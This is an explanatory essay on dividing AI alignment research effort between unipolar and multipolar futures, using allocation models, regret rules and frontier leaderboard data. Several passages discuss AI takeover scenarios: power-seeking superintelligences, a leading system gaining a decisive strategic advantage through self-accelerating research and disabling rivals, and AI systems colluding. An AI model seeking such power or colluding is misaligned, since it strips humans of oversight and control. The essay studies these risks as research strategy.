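# Dividing AI alignment research between futures with one powerful AI system and futures with many

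## One powerful AI system or many, and what research is being divided

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Most of the work to date concerns a single AI system and the person or organisation it serves. A smaller body of work concerns what happens when AI systems trade, bargain, compete or interfere with one another. The value of each kind of work depends partly on whether one powerful AI system (or one group that controls such systems) comes to dominate, or many hold power side by side. The charities, governments and companies that fund alignment research have to divide their money, and researchers have to choose their subjects, before anyone knows which will happen.

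The name for that unknown is polarity: the number of independent powerful AI systems, or groups controlling them, that shape the future.

### Unipolar and multipolar futures

A future is unipolar if one AI system, or one group controlling such systems, holds decisive power. It is multipolar if several AI systems with different controllers or goals hold power at once.

This depends on what "decisive" means, and *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), provides a usable test. Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that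 nobody can thwart could all pass the test, but the most powerful country on Earth fails it as long as other countries can resist.

Other writers divide these futures differently. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome unipolar if one superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. They ignore who built or owns the systems, which makes sense because they are asking about AI systems that seek power for themselves and end up shaping the future more or less alone. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, distinguishes AI development under one dominant actor from development spread over several competing ones. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short entry by Arnold and Dakara on a forum for alignment researchers, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the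 world. Taken literally, that includes a world in which nobody ever builds powerful AI.

These differences can change how a future is classified. If one world government commanded five superintelligent models, Bostrom would call that a singleton, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would call it multipolar if the five models together shaped the future.

### Four counts

The question "How many AI systems will there be?" conflates four numbers: developers, models, copies and principals. A developer is an organisation that trains AI models, and it may train several. Each model can run as any number of copies at the same time, and each copy works for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

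The number of copies will probably be large whatever happens to the other three. Software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the vast cost of training one system over millions of running instances (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*). A million copies could count as a million systems or as one. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research that might reduce the risk of human extinction, Critch and Krueger (2020) suggest a rule of thumb: units are separate when each has a fast internal connection between its sensors, processors and actuators but only slow connections to the other units. They resist treating such a collection as one agent because that hides the difficulty of dividing up responsibilities and balancing each unit's autonomy against the working of the whole.

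Three cases show how the counts come apart.

| Case | Developers | Models | Principals | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs a million copies of one model | 1 | 1 | 1, or up to a million if it rents the copies out | Unipolar if the company holds decisive power and keeps control of the copies |
| Ten companies have models trained in nearly the same way | 10 | 10, much alike | 10 or more | Multipolar, unless the models converge on the same goals |
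| One state controls several rival models | Several | Several | 1, if the state acts as one | Unipolar if no other power can challenge the state |

Suppose one company runs a million copies of the same AI model. If it keeps them all for its own use, they share a principal but receive different instructions and see different information, so two of them may order the same spare part or undo each other's work. If it rents them out, one copy may negotiate a lease for a tenant while another negotiates for the landlord, and the two have opposed aims although they are the same software. How widely power is spread is a separate question. If the company can retrain or switch off every copy at will, and nobody outside can challenge it, the future is unipolar even with a million AI systems negotiating within it. If customers or courts can stop the company from doing that, power may be spread widely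 even with one developer and one model.

The case of the ten companies is harder to classify. Bostrom allows that a singleton could form by convergence, if all sufficiently advanced agents came to accept fundamentally the same values or goals. Similar training does not guarantee this. Ten lawyers from the same law school, each loyal to a different client, will fight each other in court, and ten models that have each learned to serve their own company will do much the same. But the models may well share weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues list homogeneity and correlated failures among the dangers of networks of AI agents, and they suggest that systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another. So this case can be multipolar in the distribution of power and yet technically resemble a single system, because a flaw in one model is probably a flaw in all ten,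 and a repair to one may work for the others.

A state with rival models could still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since a singleton can contain many independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. But the state must have no equal abroad, and its control must be real. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as a single human stakeholder only when it is aligned and organised enough internally that an AI system can model it as one person, and they leave open how to tell when that is so. A state whose army, treasury and intelligence service each command their own model might turn out to be three stakeholders.

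### What the research is about

Road traffic supplies an everyday example of each kind of research.

Single-agent alignment is research on getting one AI system to do what its principal wants. If a passenger tells a self-driving taxi to reach the airport as fast as possible and it runs every red light, it has followed the instruction but not done what the passenger wanted. Intent alignment is a narrower property: the system is trying to do what its principal wants, whether or not it succeeds. A taxi that takes a wrong turning by mistake is still intent-aligned, but one that detours past a shop because the shop pays for visitors is not. Critch and Krueger use "alignment" more broadly, to mean good behaviour as judged by the values of another entity, such as a person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

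Multi-agent safety is research on harms that arise from the interaction of several AI systems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) includes in this category hazards that don't occur when each agent runs alone. In a small example, Hammond and colleagues took two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, and trained one on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Another model described road scenes to both, and each copy chose what to do. The mismatched pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers created the conflict deliberately and used an old model, so the results are weak evidence about real roads, but they show how cars that each follow a sensible rule can together block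 an emergency vehicle.

Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination, in which agents that share a goal fail to coordinate. They distinguish it from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when sellers' pricing programs keep prices high. They expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion may get worse with better AI, since the agents' own objectives work against the outcome people want. Their definition of conflict includes any outcome in which agents miss possible mutual gains, from a depleted fishery to a war. It can happen even between systems that each serve their principals faithfully, if the principals' interests diverge.

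Cooperative AI is the part of this research that aims to make AI systems better at reaching mutually beneficial outcomes, among themselves and with people. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out the field's scope, uses a driving example to show why commitment matters. Car A is trying to cross several lanes of dense traffic. Car B would open a gap, but only if it could be sure that A would keep moving and not stay in B's lane. Both gain if A can credibly promise this. The paper also calls for AI systems that are better at understanding others and communicating, and for research on institutions, such as well-designed congestion charges.

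Cooperative AI and multi-agent safety only partly overlap. Dafoe and colleagues include tools that help people cooperate with each other, such as translation software and reputation systems, which few people would consider safety work. Preventing collusion, meanwhile, means stopping AI systems from cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones. For example, a car that can commit to a promise can presumably also commit to a threat. Still, supporters of cooperative AI make safety central. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that promotes the field, offers a course whose opening unit, *What is Cooperative AI?*, teaches students to explain why alignment may not be enough to make AI systems safe when they interact.

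Critch and Krueger sort research by the number of human stakeholders, then by the number of AI systems they delegate to. In single/single delegation, one person or institution uses one AI system, like the passenger and the taxi. In single/multi, one stakeholder uses several systems, as when a company directs a fleet of taxis. In multi/single, several stakeholders share one system, as when a committee of governments oversees a single model. In multi/multi, many stakeholders each send AI systems into the same traffic. Within each group, they ask how people can comprehend, instruct and control the systems. Of their 29 research directions, twelve are single/single, eight single/multi, five multi/single and four multi/multi, but they decline to rank the directions, so these counts do not measure importance. The categories also leave out how power is distributed, so even a thoroughly unipolar future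 can be full of single/multi problems.

### Why the choice comes early

The division is urgent because funders can't simply wait to see which future arrives and then switch. Research takes years, and researchers need time to change fields. A doctoral student who picks a subject today will finish around the end of the decade, and a new field needs shared problems and test environments before its results start to build on each other. The formation of cooperative AI gives some idea of the pace. Dafoe and colleagues wrote their first draft in August 2019, and in February 2025 Hammond and colleagues still described their own taxonomy of multi-agent risks as a first step, though thin funding may explain some of that. A researcher who studies the internals of neural networks could learn within months to read papers on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices,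 and a game theorist could do the reverse. Original work in the other field would take longer, and how much longer is a matter of judgement. Help from AI systems may shorten both delays, so a funder who expects a lot of it has a reason to commit less now.

Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis holds that once one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will soon be incentives to add more stakeholders and systems. Outsiders will want a share of control, the creators may disagree over how to use the system or may sell copies of it, and rival groups will try to reproduce it. If the thesis is right, the multi/multi problem could arise soon after the single/single problem is solved.

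Critch and Krueger do not claim to know how well people would cope. As a hopeful example, they cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed in 1987, fourteen years after scientists found the damage. Fourteen years is fast for diplomacy but might be very slow for software that anyone can copy, which makes the example less reassuring. As a worrying example, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing firms interacted to produce one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. They conclude, as a value judgement, that it is wise to work out the technical challenges of multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the solutions. This supports starting some multi-agent work early but leaves open how much.

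To settle the amount, a funder needs answers to four questions:

1. How likely is each future? Published estimates lie far apart, and some research may itself shift the odds.
2. How much work is already being done on each kind of problem? One more researcher usually adds more where there are ten than where there are a thousand. Critch has since scored research areas partly on how neglected they are.
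3. What carries over? Some research is useful in a unipolar and a multipolar future alike, and the more of it there is, the less the funder has to bet on either.
4. Does one kind of work replace the other? Perhaps a well-aligned AI system could work out for itself how to deal with its rivals, and then multi-agent research done today loses much of its value. Perhaps success at alignment instead hands every principal a loyal and very capable representative, with all the old quarrels between principals intact, and then multi-agent research becomes worth more.

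## How to divide research effort when the future is uncertain

A funder with answers to all four questions would still need a way to combine them into an amount. For this kind of problem, economists usually describe how much good each activity does as more people join it, then move people between activities in the model until no further move helps. All the numbers in this section's calculations, including the size of the workforce, are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

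### A thousand researchers

Suppose 1,000 people work on AI alignment, x of them on single-agent alignment and y on multi-agent safety, and suppose the total value of their work is

V = A ln x + B ln y

ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more slowly as its input grows. Going from 10 people to 20 adds as much as going from 500 to 1,000. A and B are the average usefulness of each kind of research across the unipolar and multipolar futures, weighted by how likely each future is.

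Suppose a multipolar future has a 50% chance, and single-agent work counts for 1 in either future, which sets the unit and makes A = 1. Suppose also that multi-agent work counts for 0.3 in a multipolar future and for nothing in a unipolar one. Then B = (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.15, so doubling the multi-agent workforce does on average 15% as much good as doubling the single-agent workforce.

One more person adds about A/x to the value of single-agent work, or about B/y to the value of multi-agent work. While B/y is larger, moving someone from single-agent to multi-agent work raises the total value. Moves stop helping when A/x = B/y, which happens when B/(A+B) of the people do multi-agent work. In the example, this share is 0.15/1.15 = 13%, or 130 people.

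Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 do multi-agent work today. The next person is worth 0.15/50 there and 1/950 in single-agent work, so about 2.9 times as much in multi-agent work. Multi-agent research deserves only a small minority of the effort in this example, but it is still the best place for the next person. People who argue about whether a field "matters more" often confuse the share of effort it deserves with the value of adding one more person.

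The answer moves a lot with the inputs:

| Chance of a multipolar future | Usefulness of multi-agent work there | B | Best number out of 1,000 | Value of the next person in multi-agent work, relative to single-agent work, if 50 do it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.15 | 130 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.025 | 24 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.06 | 57 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.27 | 213 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.045 | 43 | 0.9 |

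If multi-agent work has no value in a unipolar future, B depends only on the product of two inputs: the chance of a multipolar future and the usefulness of multi-agent research in one. Someone who thinks a multipolar future very likely but multi-agent research nearly useless should put less into it than someone who thinks a multipolar future unlikely but the research very useful. The break-even value of B is about 0.053, so at a 50% chance of a multipolar future, a workforce with 50 multi-agent researchers is already right for anyone who puts their usefulness at about 0.1. Assuming no value in unipolar futures is probably too harsh, since copies of a single model can still interfere with each other. Raising that value to 0.1 increases B to 0.2, the best share for multi-agent research to 17%, and the ratio of B to its break-even value to 3.8.

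An extra researcher can do much more good in one area than in the other even when the present split wastes little of the total effort. Moving from 50 multi-agent researchers to the ideal 130 would do as much good as hiring about 49 extra people in the present proportions, a gain of roughly 5%. The total benefit changes little near the best split, so a funder loses little by being only roughly right.

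### Spreading without caution

The 13% comes from maximising the average result, with no risk aversion, so a gamble counts as exactly as good as its average. The 13% is therefore not insurance against being wrong about the future.

The best plan in the example divides researchers between the two kinds of work because of diminishing returns, not because the future is uncertain. If the multipolar future were certain, B would rise to 0.3, and the best split would still put 23% of people on multi-agent work and 77% on single-agent work. If the chance of that future were 50% again, but each researcher added the same amount however many others did the same work, then V = Ax + By. All 1,000 people should then do single-agent work, because each would add 1 there and only 0.15 in multi-agent work. A funder who also dislikes risk has a further reason to spread researchers, but that reason needs a separate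 argument.

80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, applies the same logic to communities of donors and workers. Its *Doing good together*, which Benjamin Todd first published in 2018, advises putting people into the most effective area until diminishing returns make it worse than the next one, then filling that one, and so on. Todd suggests that even a community that fully agrees on its priorities should put only about 40% of its people into its top area, though he warns that his percentages could easily be off by ten points. He recommends spreading people out partly for reasons other than diminishing returns, such as exploring areas that might turn out to matter.

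### Why returns should shrink like a logarithm

The logarithm is an assumption, but it is fairly well supported for research in general. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *The law of logarithmic returns* that total progress in a field with many different problems tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources spent.

Cotton-Barratt's explanation of logarithmic returns starts from how hard the problems are. Suppose a field has about equal numbers of problems that take one, ten and a hundred years of work, and that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. Researchers solve the easy ones first. Clearing the ten-year problems then takes about ten times as much work as clearing the one-year problems and brings about the same benefit, so each tenfold increase in effort produces about the same amount of progress. The result doesn't depend on researchers choosing well. Cotton-Barratt also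 tried a version in which they work on all the problems at once, knowing nothing about them, and returns fell somewhat more slowly than a logarithm would predict. In one simulation with 100 problems, raising total effort from 200 units to 1,000 cut the value of an extra unit to a quarter, while logarithmic returns would have cut it to a fifth.

A single problem can behave the same way if nobody knows how hard it is. An earlier post in the series, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, bases its estimates on this uncertainty. If a problem is equally likely to take ten, a hundred or a thousand years of work, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of solving it.

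The evidence comes from long-established fields, and none of it is about AI safety. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt points to a similar pattern in new drugs in the United States, but notes that other causes may contribute. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's count of first-rate contributors to scientific fields, which fits a logarithm in mature fields and a square root in young ones, though he doubts that this count measures progress well.

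The difference matters here because multi-agent safety is young. Square-root returns diminish more slowly, so if the next multi-agent researcher is still worth 2.9 times as much today but the value of further ones falls along a square-root curve, the best number rises from 130 to about 250. The ideal size of the field therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve, but the shape doesn't change which way to move the next person.

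The model also connects to the most common checklist in this area, which compares problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the three factors definitions that multiply into the good done by one extra person:

- Importance, which 80,000 Hours calls scale, is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem.
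- Tractability, or solvability, is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve.
- Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already has.

In the model, B represents importance times tractability, and 1/y represents neglectedness. If each doubling of effort solves the same fraction of a problem, returns are logarithmic. 80,000 Hours credits the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework to the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

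Its definitions show that a problem usually looks more pressing when defined narrowly. Much useful effort also comes from people who don't think of themselves as working on the problem. An economist who studies how to stop sellers from fixing prices may help with collusion between AI systems but would not appear among the 50. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and lowers its tractability estimate to compensate, since outsiders will already have tried many of the promising ideas. A funder who counts only self-described multi-agent researchers should therefore lower B as well, because that count makes the field look more neglected than it is.

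### A hedged portfolio and a robust agenda

Many people respond to uncertainty about polarity by looking for a robust agenda, meaning research that is useful either way. A hedged portfolio instead combines agendas that each depend on a particular future. The two can look alike because each is meant to give similar results in either future, but one may be clearly better than the other.

Suppose a funder can choose among three agendas. P is a single-agent agenda that does best in a unipolar future, Q is a multi-agent agenda that does best in a multipolar one, and R is robust across both. For simplicity, assume that half the money produces half the result.

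| Choice | Value if unipolar | Value if multipolar | Average at a 50% chance of each | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Q | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 9 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 60% P and 40% Q | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

Regret is how much less a choice delivers than the best choice would have delivered in the same future. If the funder picks P and the future turns out multipolar, the result is 4. Q would have given 10, so the regret is 6. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, in this case R.

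Yet R never has the highest expected value. If p is the chance of a multipolar future, the expected value is 10 − 6p for P and 1 + 9p for Q. Both equal 6.4 at p = 0.6, and at any other p one of them exceeds 6.4, while R is always 6. A mix of 60% P and 40% Q gives 6.4 in both futures, so it always beats R, and its maximum regret is also smaller.

Once mixing is possible, that comparison rules out R without any probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a near-consensus among decision theorists that the first step in any choice under uncertainty is to discard every option that another option matches in all possible circumstances and beats in at least one. Being equally good in both futures is not enough to recommend R, which would also have to score above 6.4 in both. At 7, it would have the highest expected value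 for any chance of a multipolar future between 50% and 67%.

Experts disagree about what to do after that step. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers a planner with two possible actions, each better in one of two possible states of the world. Manski writes that if the planner doesn't know which state is true, it is logically impossible to maximise welfare, and the planner can only look for a reasonable way to choose. A planner with believable probabilities can maximise the average result. At a 50% chance of each future, that planner picks P alone, which averages 7. The mix averages 0.6 less but protects against a bad surprise.

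A planner without believable probabilities can choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Economists have applied this rule to problems much like dividing alignment research. Manski and two colleagues used it to choose a climate policy when nobody could say which climate model was best. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes work by Cai, Golub and Hertel that uses it to choose investments in agricultural research across several scenarios for the world economy.

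*Robust Capital Budgeting* (2026), a study of how a company's headquarters should fund projects of unknown productivity, explains the problem with guarding only against the worst case. If a project might turn out useless, such a rule never invests in it, however productive it might be. A rule based on regret counts both the money wasted on a useless project and the loss from failing to fund a good one. Much multi-agent research needs such a rule because it would prove worthless in the bleakest version of a unipolar future.

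The regret rule gives a definite answer for the thousand researchers without using any probabilities. If multi-agent work is again worth 0.3 in a multipolar future and nothing in a unipolar one, the largest regret is smallest when about 96 researchers (9.6%) do multi-agent work. A funder who maximised expected value would choose the same number if they thought a multipolar future had about a 35% chance.

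The rule has two serious weaknesses. First, it ignores probabilities even when the funder has some. It recommends the 60/40 mix of P and Q to a funder who is 99% sure of a unipolar future and would do far better with P alone. Second, its ranking of the existing options can change when someone adds an option that nobody will choose. For example, a long-shot agenda worth 14 in a unipolar future and 0 in a multipolar one has a largest regret of 10, so the rule rejects it. But adding that agenda raises R's largest regret to 8 and leaves P's at 6, so if the funder can't mix agendas, the rule now picks P over R. Expected value has neither fault. Regret is best kept for cases in which the funder can't narrow the probabilities down, and even then more as a check on a decision than as a formula for one.

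### Filling gaps instead of copying the ideal split

Most funders control only a small part of the field, and the ideal split of research effort applies to the whole field, not to each funder's share. Suppose a funder can pay for ten people and agrees that 13% of all effort should go to multi-agent work. Copying that split would mean funding 1.3 people in multi-agent work and 8.7 in single-agent work. If 50 researchers are already doing multi-agent work, putting all ten people there does about 2.1 times as much good as copying the split.

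That advice holds until the gap is filled. If the other 950 people stay where they are, the multi-agent field should grow by 92 people, from 50 to about 142. A single funder with ten positions can't fill that gap. But if ten funders with twenty positions each followed the same reasoning without coordinating, they would bring the field to 250, and the last person hired would have been more useful in single-agent work.

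80,000 Hours calls the alternative a portfolio approach. A group lists its best opportunities and works out the ideal allocation of people among them, and then each member asks what would best move the group towards that allocation. The article recommends two habits to donors. A donor who finds an opportunity that clearly beats the group's usual standard can fund it until the funding gap closes or until they have covered half of it. When other donors are also interested, each can pay in proportion to their annual giving. These habits stop donors from holding back in the hope that somebody else will pay, which is rational for each donor but leaves charities spending months on fundraising.

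Other funders may also respond. Suppose a large funder wants to keep multi-agent work at exactly 13% and is free to do so. If a small funder adds ten multi-agent positions, the large one moves enough of its own money to other work to restore that share, and the field ends up with ten more people in roughly the ideal proportions. The small funder's choice of area then affects only which funder pays for which work. The gift still helps by freeing money for other good work, a benefit that 80,000 Hours argues people often leave out when they count only what would have happened without them. The gap-filling rule matters most when other funders don't adjust, either because their mandates are fixed or because they disagree.

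A funder who sees a gap in research has reason to consider why others disagree before filling it. A split of 50 to 950 between multi-agent and single-agent work is right for people who put the chance of a multipolar future at 50% and think multi-agent work would be about a tenth as useful as single-agent work in that future. Calling this a large gap means claiming to know better than these people. The funder may be right, especially if companies fund single-agent alignment because it makes their products more useful. But 80,000 Hours cautions that neglect is a good sign only when others have neglected a problem for bad reasons.

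For an individual researcher, skill can outweigh the gap. At a ratio of 2.9, someone who would be three times as productive in single-agent work as in multi-agent work should stay in single-agent work. But a game theorist may be able to fill the gap with little retraining, which might spare a machine learning specialist from having to learn game theory.

### What waiting is worth

Some of the uncertainty will shrink with time, so a funder might prefer to wait before spending the money. The benefit of waiting depends on whether the new information would change the decision.

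In the example of P and Q, if each future has a 50% chance, P is the best choice now and averages 7. A funder who knew the future in advance would pick the right agenda each time and get 10, so perfect knowledge is worth 3. If the chance of a multipolar future is 10%, perfect knowledge is worth only 0.6, because the funder would still choose P nine times out of ten. Its value peaks at 3.6 when that chance is 60%, because P and Q are then equally good.

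Real information is less reliable. Suppose a year of waiting brings a sign that points to the right future 70% of the time. The funder would follow it and average 7.75, a gain of 0.75. But research that starts a year later is worth less, and if the delay reduces its value by more than about 10%, waiting is worse than starting now. This field is slow to build, so the loss could easily be larger than that.

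Better information about the value of each agenda is usually worth less when research has diminishing returns, because the funder can choose a mix that is never far wrong instead of betting everything on one agenda. Suppose a funder who directs all 1,000 researchers thinks multi-agent work is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.05 in a multipolar future. The best compromise is to assign about 80 people to it. If the funder learned the true value, they would assign 130 or 24 instead, and the average gain would be equivalent to adding about 21 researchers, or 2% of the workforce.

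The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, found something similar in a more detailed model. A regulator decides how an AI company should divide its computing power between research that makes AI more capable, safety research and paying customers. The regulator must set the shares before learning how well safety research works, and chooses them to minimize the largest possible regret. In one case that regret was 5.90 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Learning in advance whether safety research also makes AI more capable would have cut it to zero, because this effect changes which divisions are feasible, but learning whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced it. The model describes an invented scenario, and it leaves out the cost of getting the information and the chance that the information is wrong. Gan also found that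 safety work should come relatively early under the model's main assumptions, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the future danger.

A funder can also spend money to learn more. As a very rough rule, 80,000 Hours suggests that a community should spend 5 to 30% of its resources on finding out more, by research or by trying new approaches, and it thinks that the effective altruism community, its main example, spends less. Starting some multi-agent research is one way to do this. If a few dozen people worked on collusion between AI systems for two years, a funder would learn whether people can make progress on these problems, which the funder couldn't learn by waiting. The funder would learn much less about whether the future will be multipolar. Grants that last a year or two and then come up for review let a funder start now without settling the final split.

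### Where the model fails

The logarithm breaks down when a field is very small. Taken literally, it gives the first researcher in an empty field infinite value. In practice, one person may achieve almost nothing without colleagues or a shared testing environment, and returns may rise before they fall. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas, and is unsure whether they occur in problem areas even at a very small scale. If multi-agent safety needed 100 people before it produced anything, the gap-filling rule would mislead a funder who could pay for only ten more, because those ten would produce nothing unless others joined. A funder who could pay for fifty more would bring the field to that threshold.

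The case for hedging is also weaker when an agenda needs a minimum share of the budget to produce anything. If P and Q each need at least 70%, the 60/40 mix is worth nothing in either future, and R has the smallest worst-case regret, as it did before mixing was possible. A robust agenda is therefore most attractive to a funder who can afford only one serious project. Cotton-Barratt excludes from his argument cases where one discovery is worth far more than all the rest, because progress would then come in a jump instead of following a smooth curve.

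Another weakness is that the two bets may be correlated. P and Q are a good hedge because they fail in opposite futures, but they could also fail together if both study the wrong kind of AI system or finish too late. A 30% chance of this would lower A and B in the same proportion, so the best division wouldn't change, and a funder who cares only about averages can ignore the correlation. A funder who spread the money to avoid ending up with nothing is less protected than it seemed, and would have to look for research that rests on entirely different assumptions. The model also assumes that progress in one kind of research never changes the value of the other. Whether it does is one of the main points in dispute between supporters and critics of multi-agent work.

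The inputs are the least certain part of the calculation. They include the chance of a multipolar future and the usefulness of research whose results don't exist yet, and in the table of cases, ordinary disagreements about them change the ratio from 2.9 to 0.5. On the scoring system of 80,000 Hours, where every two points mean a tenfold difference, a ratio of 2.9 is 0.9 points. The organisation treats a difference of three points or less as more like a close call, and is reasonably confident only from four points, a hundredfold difference. That standard is strict for comparing two kinds of research within the same field, because many errors, such as a wrong estimate of the danger from powerful AI, affect both equally and cancel out. An error in the chance of a multipolar future doesn't cancel, because a higher chance raises the value of multi-agent work and leaves the value of single-agent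 work unchanged.

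## How likely each future is, and whether research can change the odds

Nobody can measure the chance of a multipolar future directly, but people can measure how close today's AI developers are to each other, and in late 2026 several are very close. Whether they stay close depends mainly on whether one developer can get far ahead once AI systems do much of the research on AI, and whether a system that got ahead could disable its rivals.

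### A close race at the front

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took first place, holding it for a median of about seven weeks and never for as long as 100 days.

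Epoch AI counts changes in the leading model, and the lead passes between companies less often. When o1 replaced o1-mini as the leader in December 2024, OpenAI kept the lead, and the two models held it for 194 days. In 2025 OpenAI led again with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in succession. Epoch AI also counts any gain as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

The gaps between the leading models were still small in autumn 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, though Fable was ahead on software engineering. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1 at 166, just behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Fable's score rose two points between the two reports, as much as the earlier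 gap between first and second place. According to Epoch AI, the frontier gains about 15 points a year, so two points is less than two months of progress.

Other rankings have different leaders. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Opus 5.5 by one point and Astra by two on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. Claude Fable 5.2 then took first place, according to *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (PYMNTS). On Arena, where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Google held the top three places in late November and Meta the fourth, while OpenAI had no model in the top ten (*AI 大模型周榜*, IT之家, 2026). The best Chinese model was 22nd, but by the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the leader to it only about 56% of the time.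 *November 2026 AI Models* (TecAdmin, 2026) also lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of each other.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a few months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in its previous estimate. That figure counts an open model as caught up if its score is close enough to the older closed model's that the difference could be chance. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. Its *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts the lag on cybersecurity tasks at six to seven months.

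Epoch AI found that every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. If the American government took control of the leading American developers, several close rivals would become one principal, and its nearest competitor would be perhaps half a year behind. A political decision can therefore make a world with many developers unipolar, even if no developer pulls ahead technically.

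### How a small lead could become decisive

Many people who expect a unipolar future expect AI to speed up AI research. If a developer's best model makes its researchers faster, the next model arrives sooner and makes them faster still. Even if a rival follows the same path and stays two months behind, the gap in ability grows because each month brings more progress than the last. At 15 index points a year, a two-month lead is 2.5 points. If research ran ten times as fast, a two-month lead would be 25 points, about the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

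Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote a 2014 example from Bostrom in which one project starts six months ahead of the next. Each project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to the crossover point, after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, and then three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover point. Bostrom concludes that this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

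Two things could prevent this. First, research has steps AI may not speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. Suppose coding and experiments each take half of a project's time. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 55% of the original time, so research is only 1.8 times as fast. Second, rivals can use the leader's AI. If the leader sells its best model, it also speeds up its competitors' research, but if it keeps the model to itself, it gives up revenue that it could spend on chips.

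Evidence about the feedback loop is thin. Writing for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. They evaluated publicly available models, so their results would miss a more capable model used only inside a company. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and Mantell and Stewart report that the models could not yet replace its staff. Those tasks involve research about AI, though, and building AI requires different skills.

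The index shows one clear acceleration, from about eight points a year to about 15 after April 2024. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, so the acceleration is not evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The pace has not clearly risen since. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 a little over a year later, which is again about 15 points a year.

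When a developer reports that its models write most of its code, it is measuring their share of the work, which may be a poor guide to speed, as the example above shows. Better evidence would be progress that sped up with the same number of researchers and chips, or a growing gap between the leading company and the second. As of November 2026, public rankings show neither, but they would miss a lead that a company kept secret.

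### General ability from many weaker agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. The paper calls this the patchwork hypothesis.

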